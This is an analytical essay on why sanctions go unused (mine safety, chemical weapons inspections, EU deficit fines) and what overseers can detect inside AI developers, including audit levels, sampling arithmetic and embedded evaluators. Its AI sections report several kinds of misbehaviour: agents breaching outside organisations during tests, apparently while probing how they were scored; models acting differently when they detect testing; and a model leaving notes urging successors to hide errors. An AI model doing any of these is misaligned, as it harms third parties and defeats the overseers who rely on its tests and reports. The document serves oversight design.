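In March 1976, two explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three mine inspectors. Inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine for serious violations, which the operator corrected each time and then let recur. Congress responded in the Mine Act of 1977 with a power aimed at such operators, according to *Pattern of Violations* (2013), a regulation from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA).

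The power applies to mines with a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. MSHA can send the operator of such a mine a notice. Whenever inspectors then find another such violation, they must order miners out of the affected area until the operator has fixed it. The notice ends if inspectors issue no such order for 90 days, or if they inspect the whole mine and find no such violations.

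More than three decades later, MSHA had never successfully used this power. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) traces the failure to the rulemaking. Congress had left the agency to define a pattern of violations. MSHA proposed a definition in 1980, withdrew it in 1985 after mostly hostile comments, and issued a final rule only in 1990.

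The 1990 rule contained two limits that the Act did not require. MSHA would count only final citations, which excluded any that the operator was still contesting. It would also warn an operator before issuing a notice and give it time to improve. Some commenters objected that companies would contest every serious citation to delay the sanction. MSHA replied that proper notice was paramount because the sanction was so extraordinary. In effect, the rule let operators lower *x*, the chance that MSHA would act on a violation it had detected, by contesting their citations.

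For almost 17 years, MSHA's district offices screened mines every year, each interpreting the rule in its own way, and never put a mine on notice. After three fatal accidents in 2006, the agency introduced a computer program that identified mines with bad records. The Office of Inspector General followed the results of the five screenings between 2007 and 2009.

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
| Met the screening criteria | 89 |
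| Received a warning letter | 68 |
| District manager recommended a notice | 9 |
| Received a notice | 1 |
| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

Ten mines received no warning because MSHA headquarters had limited how many each office could take on. In one round the limit was three per district, because monitoring a warned mine took a lot of work. Of the nine mines recommended for a notice, three did not receive one after the Labor Department's lawyers, expecting a legal challenge, reviewed the citations. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, modified the citations of two more. In 2008 it modified a third mine's citations after MSHA had issued the notice, so MSHA did not enforce the notice. MSHA gave a new owner more time at one mine and excused two others for reasons such as better training.

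Most of these decisions look defensible individually, except the limits on numbers, which had nothing to do with safety. Together, they meant that an operator with a terrible record had almost no reason to fear the power.

Yet the warnings seemed to work. MSHA reported that 94 percent of the warned mines still operating at the next evaluation had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent. Operators may have believed the threat even though MSHA had never carried it out. But at 13 of the 62 warned mines, compliance worsened enough within about two years to warrant another warning. Some commenters on the 2013 rule thought operators were improving just enough to get off the list and then waiting for the next letter. An operator could also gain time by submitting an improvement plan. MSHA did not check these plans, and some were a single page long.

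### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Eight days later, the Mine Safety and Health Administration discovered that a programming error had left the mine off its most recent list of potential violators. The Office of Inspector General then found three more errors in the program. When it ran a corrected version on data from May 2010, the list grew from 17 mines to 21, because the old version had missed five mines and wrongly included one.

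Upper Big Branch might have exploded even if the computer had put it on the list. Being listed would have brought the mine a warning letter and an evaluation lasting months. Only one of the 68 earlier warnings had led to a notice, and MSHA had not enforced that notice. The closer inspection that followed a warning might have uncovered a hazard in time, but nobody can know whether it would have.

MSHA was also slow to process evidence it had collected. An inspector took dust samples at the mine on 15 March to check whether the operator had spread enough powdered limestone to stop coal dust from exploding. The agency's laboratory finished testing them on 7 April, two days after the explosion, and the inspector issued a citation the following week. MSHA's investigation concluded that coal dust had fuelled the blast.

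Detection failed in places, but inspectors had been finding serious violations at Upper Big Branch and other bad mines for years. The larger failure was that MSHA did not use its legal power to act on them. Its own rules, a shortage of staff and fear of losing in court held it back.

### Did using the power make mines safer?

MSHA put the first two mines under the full sanction in 2011. Its 2013 rule then removed the warning stage and let the agency count citations that operators were still contesting. Operators could now use an online tool to check each month whether their mine met the screening criteria.

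By October 2014, MSHA had issued seven notices, and the number of mines that met the screening criteria had fallen from 51 in 2010 to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's press release *MSHA chief*. The number fell to one in 2015 and to zero in 2016, according to the department's *No mines eligible for a Pattern of Violations, MSHA screening shows*. Joseph Main, who led MSHA during the reform, called it "a game changer".

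The agency's own before-and-after figures show that, among mines that had gone through the process by 2014, serious violations fell by 62 percent and injuries that caused lost work time fell by 48 percent. But mines with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway. Suppose inspectors find 30 serious violations at each mine in a bad year and 10 in a good one, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If a screening selects mines just after a bad year, they will average 20 violations the next year, a third fewer, even if nobody has threatened them.

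The fall from 51 listed mines to 12 is harder to explain by bad luck. Each screening covers every mine in the country, so bad luck should put about as many mines on the list in 2014 as in 2010. The coal industry was shrinking, but not nearly fast enough to explain the drop in listed coal mines from 42 to 6.

But other pressure on mine operators was also increasing. MSHA gives part of the credit to its impact inspections, which target mines with a poor record. From 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, also required listed companies to report their mines' safety records to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines that had listed owners with mines that did not, and estimated that this requirement alone reduced citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent.

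Researchers could isolate the effect of the pattern notices by comparing mines that narrowly met the screening criteria with mines that narrowly missed them, but the agency's figures do not include this comparison. The drop was large and came when the threat became real, so the reform probably helped, but the figures do not show how much of the drop it caused.

MSHA then issued no notices between September 2014 and December 2022, according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *MSHA Sees Spike in Pattern of Violations Offenders* (2024). The next two went to a Morton Salt mine in Louisiana, where loose rock threatened to fall on miners, and to Atalco Gramercy, a Louisiana alumina plant that was leaking caustic chemicals. By January 2025, inspectors had issued 96 withdrawal orders at the mine and 106 at the plant, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor releases 2nd Pattern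 of Violations screening in 2024*.

Atalco Gramercy shows that a threat can fail even after the holder has begun to carry it out. Fifteen months after the notice, an inspection of the plant found 24 serious violations, and the U.S. Department of Labor complained of a "troubling culture". The operator had little reason to doubt that inspectors would come and issue orders. Perhaps temporarily clearing part of the plant cost the operator less than a thorough repair, so *S* was too small, or perhaps the operator could not repair the plant quickly. MSHA released the Morton Salt mine from its notice in spring 2025. One notice was still in force that December, according to slides by Conn Maciel Carey (2025), an American law firm.

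Since then the power has fallen out of use again. One mine met the criteria in 2024, but MSHA decided against a notice after reviewing mitigating circumstances, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Department of Labor announces completion of 12-month safety, health screening*. In the year to September 2026, none of about 12,000 mines met them. Wayne Palmer, the agency's current head, is quoted in Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations have significant reoccurring violations* as pointing out that injuries fell to their lowest recorded rate in 2025.

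Mines may be safer, but the screening counts only violations that inspectors find. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report from groups that campaign for miners and coal communities, describes understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA and staff reductions at the tribunal that hears its cases. Conn Maciel Carey reports that the agency rehired inspectors and a Senate committee resisted a proposed budget cut, but also that results of impact inspections went unreported. MSHA now screens every mine by one method and publishes the outcome, which it did not do before 2007. To judge whether the power is now unused because mines comply, one would also need to know whether inspectors still spend as many hours underground.

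### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and almost every state belongs to it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that members have declared, and made 6,600 such inspections in the first two decades. Because a state that wanted to cheat would probably do so at an undeclared site, the convention also lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse.

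Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out the procedure:

1. The requesting state names the site and the point of entry, and explains its suspicion with supporting information.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which represents 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive. This takes a three-quarters majority, so eleven members can keep a request alive.
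3. The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
4. It may propose a different perimeter around the site within 24 hours of their arrival. If the two sides can't agree within a further 72 hours, the accused state's perimeter stands.
5. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours on the clock. The accused state may remove sensitive papers and equipment from view.

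A state can gain about four days to move or hide evidence by arguing over the inspection perimeter. The inspection power is still an unusually strong right to know, because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had used its right to request a challenge inspection by the end of 2021, according to *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021). Members had made plenty of accusations, however. In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran possessed several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, which Iran denied, but the United States never asked for an inspection. Cuba accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) mentions two likely reasons for such restraint: a request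 could expose intelligence sources, and the accused state could retaliate with a request of its own.

Syria was a much clearer case. It joined the convention in September 2013, during its civil war, and its government later attacked its own people with chlorine. Researchers whom Greengarden cites documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 percent to the government. In April 2018 an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme.

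They aimed 76 of those missiles at one research centre, Barzah. Greengarden argues that governments confident enough to bomb a building had enough information to request an inspection of it. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017 under a special decision and found nothing that violated the convention. But Syria had postponed the first visit on security grounds, which gave it more than five weeks to prepare.

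Governments created other inquiries instead. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission established whether attacks had taken place, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint body with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. It blamed Syria for several attacks, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. OPCW members then set up a team within the organisation to assign responsibility, and in January 2023 that team attributed the Douma attack to the Syrian air force.

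Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have continued to rely on inspections that the host country agrees to. When the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using a choking agent in Ukraine, OPCW experts examined evidence there at Ukraine's invitation. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, inspectors worked in the country with the new government's agreement.

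### Did disuse destroy the deterrent?

Tucker reports that in 2002, five years after the convention took effect, some officials and analysts already feared that challenge inspections would lose all credibility unless somebody requested one soon. That January, John Bolton, then the US official responsible for arms control, had called them an indispensable tool and a deterrent to would-be violators, but his government still did not request one.

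In the argument about missed audits, a firm gradually learns that its inspector may be unable to act. In this one, disuse also makes the power harder for its holder to use. Each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one more of a political event, for which other governments will expect stronger evidence. Bertha adds that the first inspection would attract intense media attention and might find nothing conclusive, because evidence can disappear, as when chlorine disperses.

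A challenge inspection that found nothing would embarrass the state that demanded it and let the accused state claim innocence, whereas a clean audit can strengthen a regulator's threat. The convention's drafters created a right to know, but governments treat a request almost like a sanction because it amounts to an accusation. The 6,600 routine inspections involved no accusation. If the OPCW had instead chosen some undeclared sites by lottery, a visit would have carried much less stigma, though members might never have agreed to that.

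It is harder to show that leaving inspection powers unused encouraged Syria. Its government could expect Russia to protect it from punishment, and Russia and China did veto sanctions in the Security Council, so an inspection that found a chlorine bomb might have changed little. The government also kept using chlorine after the fact-finding mission began, so better detection alone did not stop it.

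The convention has achieved a great deal without challenge inspections. By the end of 2021, according to Bertha, its members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles under international verification. Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared stockpiles, and nobody knows whether they have deterred states from hiding weapons. In Iran's case, the missing condition was willingness to act on a suspicion, and detection also remained weak because nobody inspected. In Syria's case, willingness was also missing, as was any sanction that Russia could not block.

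### Fines for excessive deficits

In both earlier cases, the evidence of violations was sometimes open to dispute. The EU's budget rules leave little room for such dispute. Member states are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and the EU's statistical office publishes the figures. If a country exceeds the limit, the Council, in which national governments vote, can set a deadline for correcting the deficit. A country that uses the euro can be fined if it fails to take effective action.

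In November 2003, the European Commission wanted the Council to step up proceedings against France and Germany. Too few of the other governments voted in favour, and the Council suspended the cases. The Commission challenged the suspension at the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled it the following year, but neither country ever paid a fine.

In 2011, during the euro crisis, the EU changed the voting rule to make fines harder to block. After the Council found that a euro country had taken no effective action, the Commission had 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 percent of GDP. The recommendation would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it within ten days. The Commission could also recommend a smaller fine or none.

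The first real test of the fines came in July 2016. Spain's 2015 deficit was about 5 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2 percent, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent against 2.5 percent, partly because it had rescued a bank. On 12 July the Council found that neither country had taken effective action. The standard fine would have been about 2 billion euros for Spain and 360 million for Portugal. On 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling both fines, and in August the Council agreed.

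Detection was almost perfect and the legal procedure was ready, but the holder of the power was unwilling to use it. Like the rule for challenge inspections, the reversed vote makes it difficult for a committee to block action, but somebody still has to start it, and whoever had that job became reluctant. In 2003 the Commission could press for tough measures and leave the final decision to the governments. By 2016 its recommendation would probably have decided the matter, so it would have been blamed for the fines.

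There were also sensible reasons for the decision. Both countries had been through a deep recession, and about a fifth of Spain's workforce was still unemployed. Britain had voted to leave the EU only a month earlier. A fine would also have increased either country's deficit. Portugal brought its deficit below 3 percent that same year, and Spain did so in 2018. Economic recovery explains much of the improvement, so the lower deficits are weak evidence either that leniency worked or that the threat of a fine still had some effect.

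Other remarks made the Commission look less principled. In May 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had given France more leeway on its budget "because it is France". Smaller countries could reasonably infer that the chance of a sanction for breaking the rules depended on which country had broken them.

The Commission has been more willing to punish when the sum was small and the fault was clear. In 2015 the Council followed its recommendation and fined Spain about 19 million euros because officials in the Valencia region had misreported health spending. That fits the case for graduated sanctions, but governments could learn little from it about whether they would ever be fined for a large deficit.

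The EU suspended its normal enforcement of deficit limits during the Covid-19 pandemic and brought in new rules in 2024. Fines can now be set to suit the circumstances, up to 0.05 percent of GDP for each six months without effective action. Smaller fines are meant to be easier to impose. In July 2024 the Council opened proceedings against seven countries, including France and Italy. A year later it found that Romania, already under an earlier procedure, had not taken effective action, but it could not fine Romania because the country does not use the euro. By the end of 2025 no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

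This record should lower expectations of the Commission when a sanction would hurt a government, but it is weaker evidence of how the Commission would treat companies. The governments the Commission spared help choose its members and vote on its laws, which companies cannot do. A company whose home government is ready to retaliate on its behalf is closer to Spain's position in 2016.

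## What can overseers detect inside an AI company?

The EU's statistical office publishes every member state's deficit, so anyone could see that Spain had exceeded its limit. No office publishes comparable figures about AI developers, so an overseer's chance *p* of learning about a violation depends on where in the company it happens and who else might notice it.

### What outsiders can see at each stage

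Released products are the easiest to check, because anyone can buy access to them. A researcher can ask a public model for help with a cyberattack and record whether it refuses. If ordinary testing can reveal a weakness, the probability of detection, *p*, is fairly high, and outsiders may find the weakness within days or weeks of release.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound test of one product can mislead people about the company. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models and versions for particular customers, and the public version may be the best behaved. The developer can also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool without changing the model itself, after which earlier test results may no longer hold.

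Internal deployment leaves almost no trace outside the company, so without the company's help, the chance of detection, *p*, is close to zero until something goes wrong in somebody else's systems. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also lies in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and outsiders can't see those either.

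Training runs are only slightly more visible. Outsiders can see a data centre and perhaps estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Chip purchases and construction might reveal an enormous secret project, but they wouldn't reveal that a company had skipped a safety test during an ordinary training run.

Security practice may be the hardest to observe. A researcher can probe the public login page but not the servers that store the weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and think there have probably been many more such thefts that the public has not heard about. Weak security can last for years before anyone exploits it, and a skilled thief may go unnoticed by both the company and its regulator.

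### How long detection took in 2026

It matters both whether an overseer would find out about a violation and how soon. A regulator that learns of one a year later can still impose a fine, but it can't prevent the harm.

Two of the incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems have reasonably clear dates. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test took part. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that these breaches occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

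| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); later in July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face reported the attack; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic reported it |

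A regulator with the right to demand documents can find only what the company has noticed and written down. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a regulator had demanded all of OpenAI's incident records on 17 July, it would probably have found nothing that linked the company to the attack.

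In Anthropic's case, the public did not learn of the earliest breach for three to four months. The disclosure shows only that Anthropic knew of the breaches by the time it was made. The remedy is better monitoring if the company learnt of them in late July, but a duty to report sooner if it learnt of them in April.

Governments seem to have learnt little before the public did. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

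These delays probably understate how long detection takes, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered. Hugging Face is a technology company that could recognise an attack and had good reason to publicise it. A small business or a local hospital might never have noticed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the admissions that followed included the hacking of an Australian government website, and California's attorney general has said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. The figure is a claim in a lawsuit, and some of the 80 may be minor, but if it is roughly right, the public had heard of only a small fraction of them.

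### Misconduct and malfunction

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored. A fine can't deter the agents, because they have no money to lose and don't take the AI Act's penalties into account.

Deterrence can still affect the people who decide how securely to isolate a test, how many staff should monitor it and when to stop it. The violation in the deterrence condition is then a failure to take reasonable precautions, and the gain *g* is the money and time this saves. A company that expects an inspector to examine its test environment has a reason to secure it before anything escapes.

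An overseer has to look for both incidents and poor precautions. Incidents are often dramatic but depend partly on luck, so a careless company may go a year without one and a careful company may still have one. Poor precautions are more common and within the company's control, but outsiders rarely see them. If the overseer detects only incidents, a careless company may reasonably expect to get away with it for a long time.

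### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for AI developers. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What the auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Most of what the company says |
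| 2, moderate | Months; several systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas examined | That those areas are typical and the company is not deceiving them |
| 3, high | Years; all models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
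| 4, very high | Permanent; tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, unannounced visits by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

After a level 1 audit, the auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a level 2 audit, they might say that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Neither statement would rule out a second, riskier model that the company hadn't told them about.

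To rule that out, auditors need *compute accounting*, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power and checking that no large use is missing. It is similar to checking a firm's bank statements against its invoices. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically difficult, and at the lower levels auditors would mostly have to trust the company's own figures.

When the proposal was published in January 2026, level 1 was already feasible and level 2 was expected to become so by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. The proposal's very uncertain cost estimates are 300,000 to 600,000 dollars for a level 1 audit, a million or more for level 2, and several million a year for the higher levels. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit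 if the proposal succeeds.

The two levels within reach are better at finding mistakes than fraud. A manager who plans to hide a training run can find out what a level 2 audit covers and keep the run outside it. But many safety failures involve no intent to deceive, and a level 2 audit could substantially raise *p* for a company that rushes its model testing.

### What repeated audits catch

Auditors who miss a problem one year may find it the next. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for this, with invented figures for an audit of a company's data protection. The company has *n* controls, meaning safeguards such as access restrictions or activity logs. The auditors inspect *m* of them, chosen at random, and notice a defect in an inspected control with probability *d*. If one control is defective and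 stays that way, the chance that they find it within *c* audits is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*.

With 20 controls, 8 inspections and *d* = 0.8, the auditors inspect the defective control 40 percent of the time and notice the defect in 80 percent of those cases, so a single audit finds it 32 percent of the time. One audit misses the defect with probability 0.68, and three all miss it with probability 0.68³, or 31 percent, so three audits find it 69 percent of the time. It would take eight audits to reach 95 percent.

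If the audits are annual, that is eight years, during which an AI developer may replace its models several times. Inspecting 16 controls instead of 8 raises the figure for three audits to 95 percent. Inspecting only 8 but making each inspection perfect raises it to just 78 percent, because the auditors still leave 12 controls uninspected.

In the example used throughout, a firm gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if punished, so the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the holder acts on it must exceed 0.1 to deter the firm. With one audit, the holder must be willing to act on at least 31 percent of the violations it detects. Over three audits, 15 percent is enough if the firm gains the 10 only once. If the violation instead saves the firm 10 every year until the auditors find it, the threshold stays at 31 percent, because the firm gains more the longer the violation goes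 undetected.

The formula is optimistic, partly because it assumes that the defect lasts. If a company runs a model without proper monitoring for only two months, an annual audit on a random day has a one in six chance of falling in that period, so *p* drops from 32 percent to about 5 percent. Auditors might find traces in the records afterwards, but only if somebody kept them.

It also assumes that auditors who miss a defect once are just as likely to find it the next time, but they may lack the skill to recognise it at all. Suppose they always recognise 80 percent of the kinds of defect and never recognise the rest. Three audits then find a defect 63 percent of the time, and further audits cannot raise this above 80 percent.

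Random sampling is also much better at finding common problems than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a developer's staff still understand research done largely by AI systems. If a quarter of the projects would fail such a check, auditing 17 at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in a hundred would fail, the chance falls to 16 percent. The audits would therefore be useful for detecting carelessness across a whole laboratory, but they would probably miss a single secret project.

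### When the firm knows where the auditors will look

This arithmetic holds only if the company can't predict the sample. If it knows which 8 controls the auditors will inspect, it can repair those and neglect the other 12, and *p* falls to zero. More audits don't help if the company can predict them too.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a safety figure in each of 12 rounds. In one version, the auditors check every third round. The company reports honestly in those rounds and exaggerates by 5 percentage points in the others, so the auditors never see a discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random makes a difference only if the auditors keep the list secret from the company.

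Burnat and Davidson also tried a rule under which one suspicious result leads to an audit in every later round. It failed against the company that knew the basic schedule, because that company never produced a suspicious result during an audit.

A company can also hide an exaggeration by using a small sample, because auditors have to allow for chance. For a reported rate of 40 percent, the usual margin of error is about 3 points if the company examined 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points if it examined 100. Auditors could therefore detect a 5-point exaggeration in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this, at least when the auditors check that round.

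These simulations use chosen numbers, so they don't measure how often real companies behave this way. But they show that a regulator can lose most of the value of its audits by announcing too much about them. It can publish how many audits it will carry out, which helps deterrence, and keep the dates and targets secret.

### When the model knows it is being tested

An AI model can defeat an audit of its behaviour even if its developer wants the audit to succeed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI in which models sometimes behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. Such a model resembles the company that reports honestly only in audited rounds, except that nobody at its developer has to be dishonest.

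More tests of the same kind do little to solve this. If a model recognises every test, *d* is close to zero for anything it does only outside tests. Repeating the audit then gives the same reassuring result, and the regulator may become more confident without learning anything new.

Auditors can study what the model does in real use by reading the records of its work inside the company, including the reasoning it writes down before it acts. That reasoning may be unreliable, however. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors from users. Someone with access to the training records could find such notes, but a person testing the finished product would probably never see them.

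### Employees and incident reports

Employees often know about a violation long before an auditor arrives. When the Commission's new powers took effect in August 2026, it also had a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations. Members of the public and companies that build on the models have their own complaint channels.

A violation is harder to hide when more employees know about it. If 50 employees know and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If only five know, the chance is 10 percent. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to half a percent, the chance of a report is 22 percent even when 50 know. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but seeing a colleague lose a job is likely to silence many of them at once.

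In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who are unsure what the rules allow may decide it is safer not to talk to evaluators.

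Brundage and colleagues suggest protected reporting channels for employees and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for disclosing hidden computing power. A reward gives people a reason to take some risk, but it might attract false accusations that an already busy regulator has to investigate.

Incident reporting relies on the company itself, which usually has the best evidence and so can report quickly. But the company may not notice an incident, or may not want to report it. It has more reason to be honest if someone else might reveal the incident first. Once Hugging Face had publicly described the attack, OpenAI had little chance of keeping quiet for long. Similarly, Danish taxpayers rarely hid income that their employers had already reported to the tax authority.

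A regulator could detect more unreported incidents by comparing developers' reports with reports from the victims of AI incidents and from the companies that host AI systems. If a developer had not reported an incident that others had, the omission would itself be evidence. This comparison would not reveal incidents that stay inside the developer, such as a model interfering with the company's own safety research.

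### Monitoring the chips

The chips that train frontier models are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes relying on this to verify compliance with a treaty led by the United States and China. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory.

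One proposed treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. It would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the higher one in about two years. The chip limit would therefore make a large hidden training run very slow, but some smaller runs that require approval could still be hidden.

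The inspectors inside the monitored facilities would first try to determine whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips to do some of this checking, but those still have to be developed, so inspectors would initially need constant physical access. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

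Chip monitoring would raise *p* most for large secret training runs, which are hard to detect by other methods. It would have done little to detect the incidents of 2026. Even in a fully monitored data centre, a record of how much computing power OpenAI used would not have shown that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### What became of the September pledge?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. If they kept their word, outsiders could watch training and internal deployment as they happened.

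Anthropic first chose Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm that it already ran a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. An evaluator that earns more from selling the company's products than from inspecting them has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

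Sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

On 15 October Anthropic gave a team from METR the promised access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives more detail on the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, and employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are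 built. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

That last right is valuable because readers can discover that something is missing even if they can't learn what it is. But METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Infobae notes that organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, which studies biological risks, need the company's approval before publishing.

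OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training, mostly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

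Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo stresses in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

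Apollo's review of OpenAI has considerable limits. UA.News reports that the two agree in advance which claims, models and periods Apollo will examine, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, though not just because it is unfavourable. It can also restrict how much evidence Apollo publishes. Agreeing on the scope makes the work manageable, but, as with any predictable sample, OpenAI knows in advance which models and periods will not be examined.

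Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Judging by the reported terms, he is right. Apollo's access probably resembles a level 2 audit of one subject. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to level 3, but that level would also require authority to examine any system, including the model design details that Anthropic withholds.

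Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners have permanent desks inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the state and a bank can't remove them, whereas the AI evaluators are there by invitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody heeds their findings.

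The evaluators can still raise *p* for a government, because a regulator can read a published report and then use its own powers to demand the evidence behind it. How quickly this happens depends on the pilots. Even if Apollo's team started on the day of the announcement, its four months would not end until mid-March 2027.

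## Would governments use their powers against an AI developer?

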